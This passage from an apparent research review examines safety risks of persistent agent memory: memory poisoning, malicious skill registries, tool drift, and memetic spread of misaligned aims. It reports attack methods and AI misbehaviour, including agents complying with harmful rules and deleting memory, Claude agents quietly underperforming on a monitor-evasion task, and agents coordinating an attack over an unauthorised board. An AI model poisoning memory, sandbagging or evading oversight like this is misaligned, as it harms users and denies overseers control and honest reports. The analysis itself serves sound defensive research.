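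TEPA has to recognise when two entries concern the same thing, which is easy for a customer's address but hard for loosely worded advice. When the researchers corrupted 20 per cent of the labels recording these matches, success during the reversal fell from 95 to 78 per cent. On a test with a very long history, TEPA scored zero, while the store that kept everything active scored 35 per cent. In a simulation of changing user preferences, the store that kept everything active scored 14 per cent during the reversal, an agent without memory 84 per cent and a version of TEPA 87 per cent. Over the whole simulation, that version and the agent without memory were statistically indistinguishable, so even a good store can fail to improve on having no memory.

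Lam and colleagues propose to let entries fade with time instead. Their framework, which they have not tested in experiments, gives an entry the weight

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since a search last successfully retrieved the entry, η sets how fast entries fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system archives entries whose weight falls below a threshold. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a note that the agent used yesterday has a weight of 0.97, and one it last used 60 days ago has a weight of 0.14. This could remove the wrong note. If the shop's agent applies the outdated seven-day rule every day, the rule stays fresh, while a correct rule about shipping batteries that comes up twice a year fades away.

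### Correct entries in the wrong setting

An accurate, current entry can still do harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication. The search retrieves the notes because both patients have the same illness, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

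Harmless personal preferences can have a similar effect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences change the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. In one scenario, the stored notes include the user's preference for skimming novels. When the agent then has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, it chooses a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one.

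The researchers built 105 scenarios and ran each with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. They counted the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. If r_b is this share with the biased memories and r_n the share with the neutral ones, the drift is

Δ = r_b − r_n

Subtracting r_n removes the effect of simply having memories in the context. If a tool has four important settings, and the biased memories worsen two of them while the neutral memories worsen none, then Δ = 2/4 − 0/4 = 0.5.

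All eight models drifted. The neutral rate was between 0.05 and 0.12 and the biased rate between 0.38 and 0.83, so Δ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. The effect also appeared with three widely used memory systems, which often removed the personal context when they stored a preference. For example, a remark about novels became a general instruction to be quick.

Dabas and colleagues searched for the worst case. A model revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter drift. Some of the drift came from words that appeared in both the memory and the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios that shared no such words, Δ fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4.

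Real tools can have the same weakness. A scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged about 10 per cent as having settings that a preference might influence. The researchers then tried to cause drift in a sample of 100 tools, and succeeded with 42 of the 50 flagged tools but 3 of the 50 others. In one case, the agent made a code repository public although it contained health software that had to stay private.

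Neither of the defences tested was good enough. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories reduced GPT-5.4's biased rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still well above its neutral rate of 0.07. A separate model that filtered memories by relevance removed every biased one from the benchmark, where the personal and professional settings are unrelated. But on 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. In one such case, a note that a user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer matters for planning meals because it implies that the user is a vegetarian.

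Agents can also reuse tools they have written in settings the tools were not written for. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the first task was to extract an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and save a tool for this. The second task involved another archive, which might contain a file path that led out of the folder and into system files. On average over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. In slightly more than half of these failures, the tool was insecure. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task required.

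The agent had no reason to notice the problem during the first task, because an insecure tool can extract a harmless archive correctly. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes, which together can identify a patient. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each tool for security faults before it enters the library and checking it again before the agent uses it in a new context, but they have not tested this.

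Liu and colleagues found that the eleven newer models reused tools unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of cases. A reminder that stored tools may be unsafe reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 56 to 16 per cent but left Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 40 per cent. Claude had resisted misleading feedback, but it evidently still reused insecure code it had written itself.

### Whether risk grows with the store

If these faults accumulate, an agent should become less safe as its store grows. Al-Tawaha and colleagues show that counting the agent's mistakes each month can be a misleading way to check this. They had an assistant work through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, from January 2000 to August 2001. The number of unsafe responses rose over time, but it also rose for an assistant that kept no memory. Enron was heading for collapse, so the emails became more numerous and more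 sensitive.

To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the test questions the same and changed only the store. They replayed the first 200 interactions, saved a copy of the store, and asked 40 questions that the agent could answer using this copy but could not add to it. Then they did the same with the first 400 interactions, the first 600 and so on. The agent answered each question once with the store and once without. An answer counted as a memory-induced violation only if it was unsafe with the store, safe without it, and contained unsafe material that they could trace to a stored entry. For a memory design a and a history of ℓ interactions, the rate is

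q_a(ℓ) = (number of memory-induced violations) / (number of questions)

If 12 of the 40 answers met all three conditions, the rate would be 0.3.

They tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registry, each with about 4,000 interactions. The rate usually rose as the store grew. In the invented workplaces, designs that searched their whole history by meaning reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, while the design that kept only recent material stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text, because summaries can combine details from separate cases. Rates were lower on the Enron emails but followed the same pattern.

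When the researchers shuffled the history, most designs still became less safe as it grew, so the amount of stored material mattered more than the order it arrived in. MemTree, which arranges entries in a tree, was an exception and did much better with a fully shuffled history.

The rates are a poor guide to everyday risk, because the test used only questions on which at least one design had failed in a pilot. Rates on randomly chosen questions were lower, but they also rose. The measure also leaves out cases where memory prevented an unsafe answer, so it can't show the net effect of having a store. But a separate count of all unsafe responses was higher with memory than without.

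The store can become more dangerous even when new entries are unrelated to the old ones. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its memory in plain text files, and a related agent called SeClaw. Each agent had a note describing a routine that would expose passwords or similar secrets if followed uncritically. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated programming work to the memory. None of the seven combinations of agent and model exposed a secret in the 20 test tasks without this extra text, but all seven did with 20,000 tokens of it, in 10 to 35 per cent of tasks. No agent pointed out the danger. The researchers suggest that the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions and made handling secrets look routine.

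An operator could reduce these risks by limiting searches to recent entries, but the agent would miss older lessons that are still useful. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks retrieved entries before the model answers.

Agents can also become safer through what they store. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could revise the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's revised file to four models and exposed them to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often with the revised file than with the original for all four models, and for the weakest model the rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. About a quarter of randomly sampled Moltbook posts dealt with security or attacks, so the agents had probably picked up warnings from the forum.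 The revised file came from a single agent, however, and a forum with different posts might have had the opposite effect.

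## Poisoning by outsiders

The shop's agent reads text that strangers write. A customer might falsely claim by email that the shop now refunds damaged goods without a photograph. If the agent accepts the claim once, it gives away the price of one lamp. If it also saves the claim as a policy, it may repeat the mistake on every later return.

Prompt injection is text that an outsider plants to steer an agent. In memory poisoning, the outsider gets the agent to store a harmful entry, which affects later tasks. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email in which an outsider disguises an instruction to forward invoices to a certain address as the user's own preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the "preference" might leak every later invoice, even after the email has left its context.

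Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that ending a session clears a prompt injection from an ordinary agent but not from one that saves what it learns. They tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that writes its own memories and skills, and all 40 persisted.

An attack does more damage when agents share a store. If fifty copies of the approved model θ\* use the same store, all fifty can retrieve the false policy after just one of them reads the email. Resetting their weights wouldn't undo the attack, which changed only the store.

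### Writing, retrieval and use

A poisoned entry has to get through three stages before it does harm. The harmful content must survive any summarising or filtering before it is stored, a search must then return it for a later task, and the agent must act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these stages writing, retrieval and utilization.

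Let w be the probability that the agent stores the entry, and r the probability that a relevant task both retrieves it and acts on it. If these events are independent, the chance of harm within n relevant tasks is

P(n) = w × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

With the invented values w = 0.6 and r = 0.4, the chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after one task. It rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 0.60, after ten tasks, even though the attacker does nothing in between.

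The formula also suggests that, over repeated tasks, a defence helps more by lowering w than by lowering r. Halving either r to 0.2 or w to 0.3 lowers the chance after one task to 0.12. After ten tasks, the chance is 0.54 with the lower r but only 0.30 with the lower w, because an entry that never reaches the store cannot be retrieved in any later task.

Real attacks don't satisfy the assumption that storage and retrieval are independent. Zang and colleagues tested four published attacks on four memory systems and found that changes meant to make an entry easier to retrieve reduced the share of entries stored from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. Rewriting during storage also made entries harder to find. Searches returned 93.1 per cent of the harmful texts when the researchers stored them unchanged, and 77.9 per cent after the memory system had processed them.

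### From direct access to ordinary reading

Early research assumed that attackers had more access than most outsiders do. AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues published in 2024, showed that an attacker who can put entries directly into the store can take over an agent's actions. But someone who can already write to a company's database has many other ways to cause harm. In MINJA, by Shen Dong and colleagues (2025), the attacker only uses the agent as any user might, and gets it to carry out and save a harmful plan.

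*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) calls both assumptions impractical, since even MINJA's attacker needs to talk to the agent. That objection is fair for a private assistant, but the shop's agent talks to every customer, and what it learns from one can affect how it treats the next.

Torres and colleagues studied attackers who can only send the user an email or a calendar invitation. They tested five memory designs with four models in a simulated office, using 16 scenarios. The agents stored the harmful content in about 98 per cent of attempts, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60 per cent. ExpeL, which learns from past attempts, was the least affected, at 28 to 63 per cent depending on the model. The researchers think it was less affected because it treats memories as examples rather than facts. ExpeL was no safer overall, since it obeyed ordinary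 prompt injections 92 per cent of the time.

### MPBench

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, built MPBench to measure separately whether an agent stores a harmful instruction and whether the stored entry affects later answers. It has 3,240 cases with harmful instructions and 2,997 harmless ones for counting false alarms. In each harmful case, the agent does a task that involves an outside document, message or tool result containing the instruction. The researchers check whether the agent has stored it, then ask a related question in a new session to see whether it affects the answer. The attacker can't read or change the store, pose as the user, or find out which model the agent runs on.

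Both agents in the test, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the share of attacks that each agent stored, and the share of those stored entries that affected the later session.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored (%) | OpenClaw: then had an effect (%) | Hermes: stored (%) | Hermes: then had an effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
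| Conditional command | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repeated claim | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| False fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Harmful step in a new skill | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |

OpenClaw doesn't turn its experience into skills automatically, so the last class doesn't apply to it.

The benchmark's headline success rate, an average of 50.46 per cent, measures how often attacks stored an entry, whether or not it went on to cause harm. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results shows that about 5 per cent of attacks on OpenClaw and 43 per cent of those on Hermes got through all three stages.

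The same model ran both agents, so the difference must come from their harnesses. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it puts its saved memory into the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw sees an old entry only when it searches. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent learn also make it easier to poison. Their tests were somewhat artificial, because the researchers often supplied the outside content directly and labeled it as untrusted. In real use the agent would fetch the content itself, perhaps without a label.

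A poisoned skill can become more entrenched with use. Dash and colleagues note that Hermes treats every step that ran without an error as sound and builds later revisions around it. Chalef and colleagues' formula for ranking skills could have a similar weakness. For example, a skill might order the right replacement lamp but also send the customer's address to a stranger. If the test checks only the order, each use counts as a success and moves the skill up in later searches.

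### MemoryDojo

MPBench follows an entry into one later session. MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows an entry through up to 60 tasks while the agent keeps adding to its store. It contains 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one domain. Another 31 mix the domains, and the last 31 repeat those mixed sequences with about 48 harmless conversations already in the store.

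The researchers added one harmful instruction to one tool result in the first task, then let the agent continue. They compared five memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the results for sequences within one domain:

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction (%) | Later tasks that retrieved it (%) | Later tasks affected (%) | Runs affected at least once (%) |
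|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |

Four of the systems nearly always stored at least part of the instruction, but the effects differed widely. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but returns short facts extracted from it. In one banking run, the record contained the harmful instruction word for word, but the facts returned by the search did not include it. Graphiti also had the lowest share of affected tasks with each of the three other models the researchers tried.

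The independence assumption can be very misleading, as it is for Letta. If each later task had independently carried a 15.3 per cent risk, at least 40 per cent of runs of these lengths would have gone wrong at some point. Only 16.7 per cent did, so the harm was concentrated in a few runs where the instruction had taken effect.

When another model revised the harmful text to suit each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose to between 9.3 per cent for Graphiti and 46.3 per cent for Letta. The instruction also spread into new entries, which would remain if the original entry were deleted. With A-MEM, 40 per cent of the tasks that retrieved harmful content retrieved a copy the system had written after the attack, and this rose to 63 per cent with the revised text.

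Earlier harmless memories gave some protection. In the mixed sequences that began with a populated store, the attack affected no later tasks with Letta and between 1.5 and 5.3 per cent with the other systems. Ordinary drift, by contrast, tended to get worse as the store grew. A harmful entry is less likely to enter the context when the store holds more material, whereas in drift the accumulated material itself causes the problem. But the protection is limited. Even with a full store, Memora carried out the attack at least once in 45 per cent of runs. Zang and colleagues found that their own attack still succeeded 59 to 69 per cent of the time against stores with 3,000 harmless entries.

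### Skills from public registries

An outsider can also publish a harmful skill and wait for people to install it. The user then carries out the writing stage for the attacker. A large campaign of this kind, called ClawHavoc, targeted OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub. Koi Security disclosed it on 1 February 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the skills imitated popular ones and installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. To publish, the attackers needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

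Estimates of the campaign's size differ. One audit, which *SkillSieve* (2026) cites, found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of those belonged to ClawHavoc. By 5 February, the security firm Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Cisco counted just over 800, or about a fifth of the registry, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026). Other incidents have followed. In June, the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU described a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

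Broader surveys give much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reported 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, checked the 157 by hand and confirmed malicious intent in only 95, about one in a thousand of the skills surveyed. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, but 81 per cent came from two accounts. Yang, Ying and colleagues re-checked these too, and confirmed 148 of the 193 that remained after they removed duplicates.

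Some counts are too low, however. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 across seven registries, including 262 in three registries that already claimed to check their skills. The number of malicious skills at any moment seems to depend mostly on whether someone is running an attack campaign, so a single percentage is a poor predictor of the risk of installing a skill next month.

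A malicious skill can carry an attack in a script or in its written instructions, which work only if the model follows them. Guo and colleagues generated thousands of malicious skills and ran them in a sealed test environment. The attack worked in 94.5 per cent of those with harmful code and 75.8 per cent of those with harmful instructions. The best detector built for skills found 98.4 per cent of the attacks in code but did far worse on attacks in instructions. An attack can also be split between the script and the instructions so that neither looks harmful alone.

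Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's rule-based detector never blocked a harmless skill, but it caught only 7.4 per cent of the malicious ones. Skill-vetter, a procedure that a coding agent follows, performed best overall, catching 93.0 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly blocking 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. It cost about a tenth of a cent per skill with the small model Qwen3.6 and 51 cents with GPT-5.4, where it wrongly blocked 31 per cent of the harmless skills.

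Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a burden when most skills are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 new skills were malicious, Skill-vetter would catch 93 of them and also block about 624 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 13 per cent of the skills it blocked would be malicious. People who see this many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

In 151 of the 177 cases that skill-vetter missed, the model had identified the harmful behaviour but classified it as harmless or irrelevant. After the researchers revised skill-vetter's instructions to correct such errors, its overall accuracy improved in eight of nine settings.

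### Tampering in a live setting

Benchmarks use attacks that researchers prepare in advance. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead let twenty AI researchers interact freely with OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts and access to a chat server. Some of the researchers tried to make them misbehave. Three of the reported cases involved the memory of one agent, Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

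A researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a set of rules for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful rules. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after he reworded them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and shared the link with another agent without being asked. Anyone inspecting Ash's memory would have seen the same harmless-looking link before and after the change.

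In another case, a researcher adopted the owner's display name. Ash noticed the deception in the existing channel, where it could compare account numbers, but in a new private channel it accepted the false identity and deleted its memory files. In the third case, a researcher accused Ash of violating his privacy. Under pressure, Ash removed names and other details from its memory but refused to delete the whole file.

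These cases show that such tampering can happen, but not how often it would. The agents also had far more freedom than OpenClaw's developers recommend. The developers advise against letting strangers talk to an agent directly, but a shop that uses its agent to serve customers has to allow this.

### Defences at the point of writing

Operators can try to stop a harmful entry before the agent reads it, when the agent stores it, or when a search returns it. The table shows the measured effects. Percentages in different rows come from different attacks, so readers can't use them to rank the defences.

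| Defence | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text (PromptArmor) | Catches 68% of attacks | Flags 1% of harmless text |
| Labels marking outside sources as untrusted | Successful attacks fall from 67–73% to 51–56% | None reported |
| Merging of contradictory entries | Successful attacks fall from 67–73% to 41–48% | None reported |
| Strict policy on what the agent may store | Harmful entries stored fall from about 98% to 15% with three of four models | Small loss of accuracy |
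| The same policy with a check at retrieval | Successful attacks fall from about 60% to under 12% with the same three models | Answer scores up to 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Separate stores | Not measured | Not measured |

Dash and colleagues tested the filter on MPBench, where it was the best of four filters. It caught 84 per cent of attacks that contained an obvious sign such as a command, but only 43 per cent of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. The other three missed more attacks, and two of them also flagged about half of all harmless text. Retraining them on memory attacks helped little. Torres and colleagues found a larger gap when they ran the same filter on GPT-5.4-mini. It detected 85 per cent of harmful emails that gave orders, but only 6 per cent of those that made polite requests or false statements.

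Source labels help the agent weigh an entry after retrieving it. Zang and colleagues found that labels barely affected retrieval but influenced what the agent decided to do. They didn't report whether the agent also began to ignore useful information from outside. Such a change could matter a great deal to the shop, since nearly everything it knows about a broken lamp comes from the customer.

A policy on writing can use the same information earlier. Torres and colleagues built three versions. In the middle one, a model rates each proposed entry from 0 to 1 for its future usefulness (u), the reliability of its information (r), how far its type could steer the agent (t), and how well known its origin is (o). Ordinary code then computes

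U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

and admits the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction has t = 1. If it comes from the shop's supervisor, with o = 1, then V = 0 and the agent may store it. If it comes from an untrusted email, with o = 0.2, then V = 0.8 and the policy rejects it. But contact details have t = 0.1, so a supplier's false new address from the same email gets V = 0.08. If the model also rates the address as very useful, the agent stores it. This version still let through most of the attacks.

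In the strictest version, whose results are in the table, one model is asked directly whether an entry could do harm, and a second checks whether the attack has misled the first. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the model. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it still admitted 77 per cent of harmful entries, though the extra check at retrieval brought successful attacks down to 20 per cent. The researchers measured the drawbacks in a simulated working week they designed themselves, and these may be greater in a real office. The attackers in these experiments, and in those by Zang and colleagues, didn't know about the defences, and an attacker who did might get around some of them.

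Separate stores would limit how far an entry can spread. MemoryDojo indirectly supports this, because harmful entries affected tasks in other domains less often than tasks in their own. If each of the shop's customers had a separate store, one customer's false policy could never reach another customer. But the agent would lose the main benefit of a shared store, since a lesson from the cracked lamp wouldn't help with the chipped mug. As a compromise, the shop could keep each customer's details separate and let only staff approve entries in the shared rules. The supervisor's correction about express replacement would then reach every copy, while a claim in a customer's email would stay in that customer's file.

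## Goals and dispositions carried in stored text

Most entries in the shop's store hold facts or methods, such as the seven-day limit or the steps for an express order, but an entry could also hold an aim. Suppose the agent notices that human staff often overrule it and writes, "Keep customers away from the help desk where possible." No outsider planted this note, and it isn't about any particular task. Every copy of the agent that reads it may start steering customers away from human staff, although nobody at the shop wants that.

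Stored text can certainly carry goals, because developers already give agents goals in written instructions. It can also carry dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in certain ways or towards certain ends. For example, the instructions that one agent rewrote on Moltbook made four models more resistant to attack. It is much less clear whether an agent would write down a goal that conflicts with its training, and whether other copies would adopt it.

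### How a belief can change an aim

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues that what an agent remembers can change its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its developers intended. Most new beliefs, such as which folder reports belong in, only make an agent better at its job, but some change what a value applies to. Herd gives the example of a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems are people too. If it stores this conclusion, later copies may apply those values to a much larger group.

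Suppose the shop's agent negotiates with a supplier's AI agent. If its memory store contains the sentence "AI agents are people", it might try to be as helpful to the supplier's agent as it is to customers, and reveal the highest price the shop would pay. Its weights would still be the ones that testers approved. Herd would like developers to prevent such learning, but he doubts that they can cleanly separate it from useful learning. The sentence about AI agents looks much like an ordinary note on how to treat suppliers.

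Herd acknowledged that his evidence was thin. Some users of ChatGPT, which has a memory feature, had reported meeting a persona called "Nova" that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. In other reports, models that talked to each other at length made radical statements about their values. Herd had not reproduced any of this. A model may also produce such statements because the conversation invites them, and claiming to want to survive doesn't show that this aim guides what the model does in other tasks.

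When Herd wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. Many agents now do, so researchers can run the test he suggested for his argument, which is to let an agent form new beliefs in a simulated text world. In October 2026, researchers published an experiment on misalignment that spreads itself among AI systems.

### How a rare aim might become common

Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how an aim might pass from one copy of an agent to many. "Memetic" spread is the spread of an idea by copying. In his main example, an agent at an AI company objects to how the company treats AI systems. This has only trivial effects in most tasks, but occasionally the agent writes a note to make later instances (running copies of the same model) care more about AI welfare.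 Over time, this concern could become a long-term aim strong enough for agents to secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

The argument has four steps:

1. In some rare situation, one instance acquires a long-term aim.
2. The aim gives it a reason to influence later instances, which could work towards the same end.
3. A shared store gives it a way to reach them.
4. The aim becomes common, although it began as an exception.

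Mallen himself calls the risk "currently speculative". There is more evidence for some of these steps than for others.

Models do misbehave in rare situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that sometimes ignored instructions to get around an obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002 per cent of its outputs, it was also dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. But the model was generally trying to finish its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal. Mallen expects long-term aims to come from unusually ambitious tasks or from an agent's reflection on what it values, but he has no clear example of either.

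The claim that a long-term aim gives an agent a reason to influence later instances rests mostly on logic. An agent that wants AI systems to be treated better for years to come could gain a great deal by changing what later copies want, while one that cares only about its current task would gain nothing. Of the odd aims that might arise, long-term ones are therefore the most likely to make an agent try to pass them on.

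Some real cases look like this. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot characters called "spiral personas". According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn after release, these characters persuade users to start the same persona in other chats, share the prompts that produce it, and post descriptions of it online. However, people do all the copying, and it's hard to tell whether the model has an aim or is playing a part its users enjoy.

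*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes a case at Anthropic in which a disposition apparently spread through a shared store. Several Claude agents sharing a notebook had to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned, and a program scored the data they produced. One agent accepted that this was legitimate safety research but was uneasy about getting better at evading monitors. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The scores looked normal, and three days passed before anyone noticed that progress was slow and read the notebook.

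The agents had the same weights and the same task, so some of them might have become reluctant without reading the note. An identical group with separate notebooks would have shown how much the sharing mattered. Their scruple also concerned only one task and served no long-term aim. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that developers should want a model to invent such techniques without hesitation, but agrees that it should refuse openly instead of quietly doing less.

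Agents can also create a channel that nobody gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days. About 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026). *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case, adds that at least twenty agents questioned in their reasoning whether to join in this or other cheating, and that METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a human. The shared text helped hundreds of agents act together, but OpenAI was testing these agents, and they may all have had the same reason to cheat before they read the board.

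Whether a rare aim becomes common depends partly on where the note is. If an agent puts it in a file that the harness loads into every session, one note reaches every copy. If the harness has to search for it, the note must keep turning up and agents must keep renewing it. Suppose a note appears in n tasks before someone deletes it, that an agent adopts its aim with probability a, and that an agent with the aim writes a fresh note with probability w. Each note then produces on average

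R = n × a × w

new notes. With the invented values n = 50, a = 0.05 and w = 0.2, R is 0.5 and the aim dies out. If agents with the aim deliberately try to pass it on, w might be 0.8 instead. R is then 2, and ten rounds of copying would turn one note into about 1,000.

This is why the motive to influence later instances matters so much to Mallen's argument. MemoryDojo, the poisoning benchmark, has shown that harmful instructions can spread into new entries. But the agents that Lenton and colleagues tested often failed to find even their own useful notes, which would make n small. The number a is the least certain, because a model trained to be honest and harmless may read a note that has a harmful aim and ignore it.

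### The Grok episode

In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen points to one public case of a trait spreading after release. For a period in 2025, Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI that replies to people on the social network X, often referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Mallen thinks the trait spread through the internet, where one instance can read another's posts.

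The episode shows that a strange trait can become common in a chatbot that millions of people can see. It is weaker evidence that instances passed the trait to each other. Users provoking the name on purpose or a change to Grok's instructions could have had the same effect, and Mallen's account doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Grok called itself by an offensive name, but that also doesn't mean it had a long-term aim. Mallen doesn't report that Grok tried to influence later instances of itself. And the posts were public, whereas the agents in his example act in secret.

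### Why early tests may miss a rare aim

Suppose an agent acquires a dangerous aim in one task out of 100,000. If testers try 10,000 tasks, the chance that they never see it happen is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If copies of the agent then carry out a million tasks, it will happen about ten times on average, and the chance that it happens at least once is over 99.99 per cent. The numbers are invented, but developers can rarely test an agent on as many tasks as it will later perform. If the copies share a store, one case might be enough to affect the other tasks, whereas without a store each case would end with its task.

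Mallen adds that testers can't easily reproduce the store. They can fill an artificial one with as many entries as the real one will eventually hold, but it is much harder to imitate the long series of decisions about what to write, keep and delete that produces a real store's contents.

Anthropic's experience supports his doubts about early tests. In 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Each incident involved a single instance that did not try to coordinate with others, so the incidents provide no evidence about whether aims spread.

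### Whether selection favours dangerous aims

A critic in the online discussion of Mallen's essay doubts that selection among stored notes would favor dangerous aims. The critic expects this selection to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, and argues that if reinforcement learning has not produced a power-seeking agent, selection among notes probably won't either.

Selection also tends to favour notes that produce results quickly. Suppose the shop keeps notes that lead to high ratings. It can see within a day whether "Offer a discount when the customer is angry" works, but a note that serves a plan for next year does nothing for ratings now and may be deleted. If the shop selected notes by their results after six months, it could complete only two rounds a year. The critic therefore expects sloppy work and cheating to spread before any long-term plan does. One simulated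 agent learned to give unrequested refunds, which fits this prediction.

Mallen replies that a dangerous aim might arise from an ambitious task or from reflection, not necessarily because it is the most successful aim, and then persist because the agents that hold it try to preserve it. He also thinks long-term thinking comes more naturally at work than in training. A training exercise has almost no effect on the world after it ends, while a working agent's project continues and later instances can still influence it.

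The critic accepts that agents at work have more reason to think about the long term, but points out that the underlying model is still Claude or GPT, whatever notes it reads. The critic doubts that even a determined search would find a text that turns a current model into a schemer, an agent that secretly works against its developers, but is less confident about future memories that aren't text. Mallen agrees that successful training lowers the risk of spread, but still thinks spread is a greater risk than scheming that develops in training.

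For today's text stores, the critic's position looks stronger. The experiments on drift found shortcuts, carelessness and outdated rules, but no agent that had developed a long-term aim, although the researchers weren't looking for one. The critic concedes that the inference from training is weaker if developers work hard to prevent scheming in training and do nothing about it afterwards. A vetted checkpoint with an unreviewed store comes close to that situation.

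### Reflection saved to memory

An agent can save conclusions about its own values just as it saves other lessons. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a shared store would pass those conclusions on to other instances.

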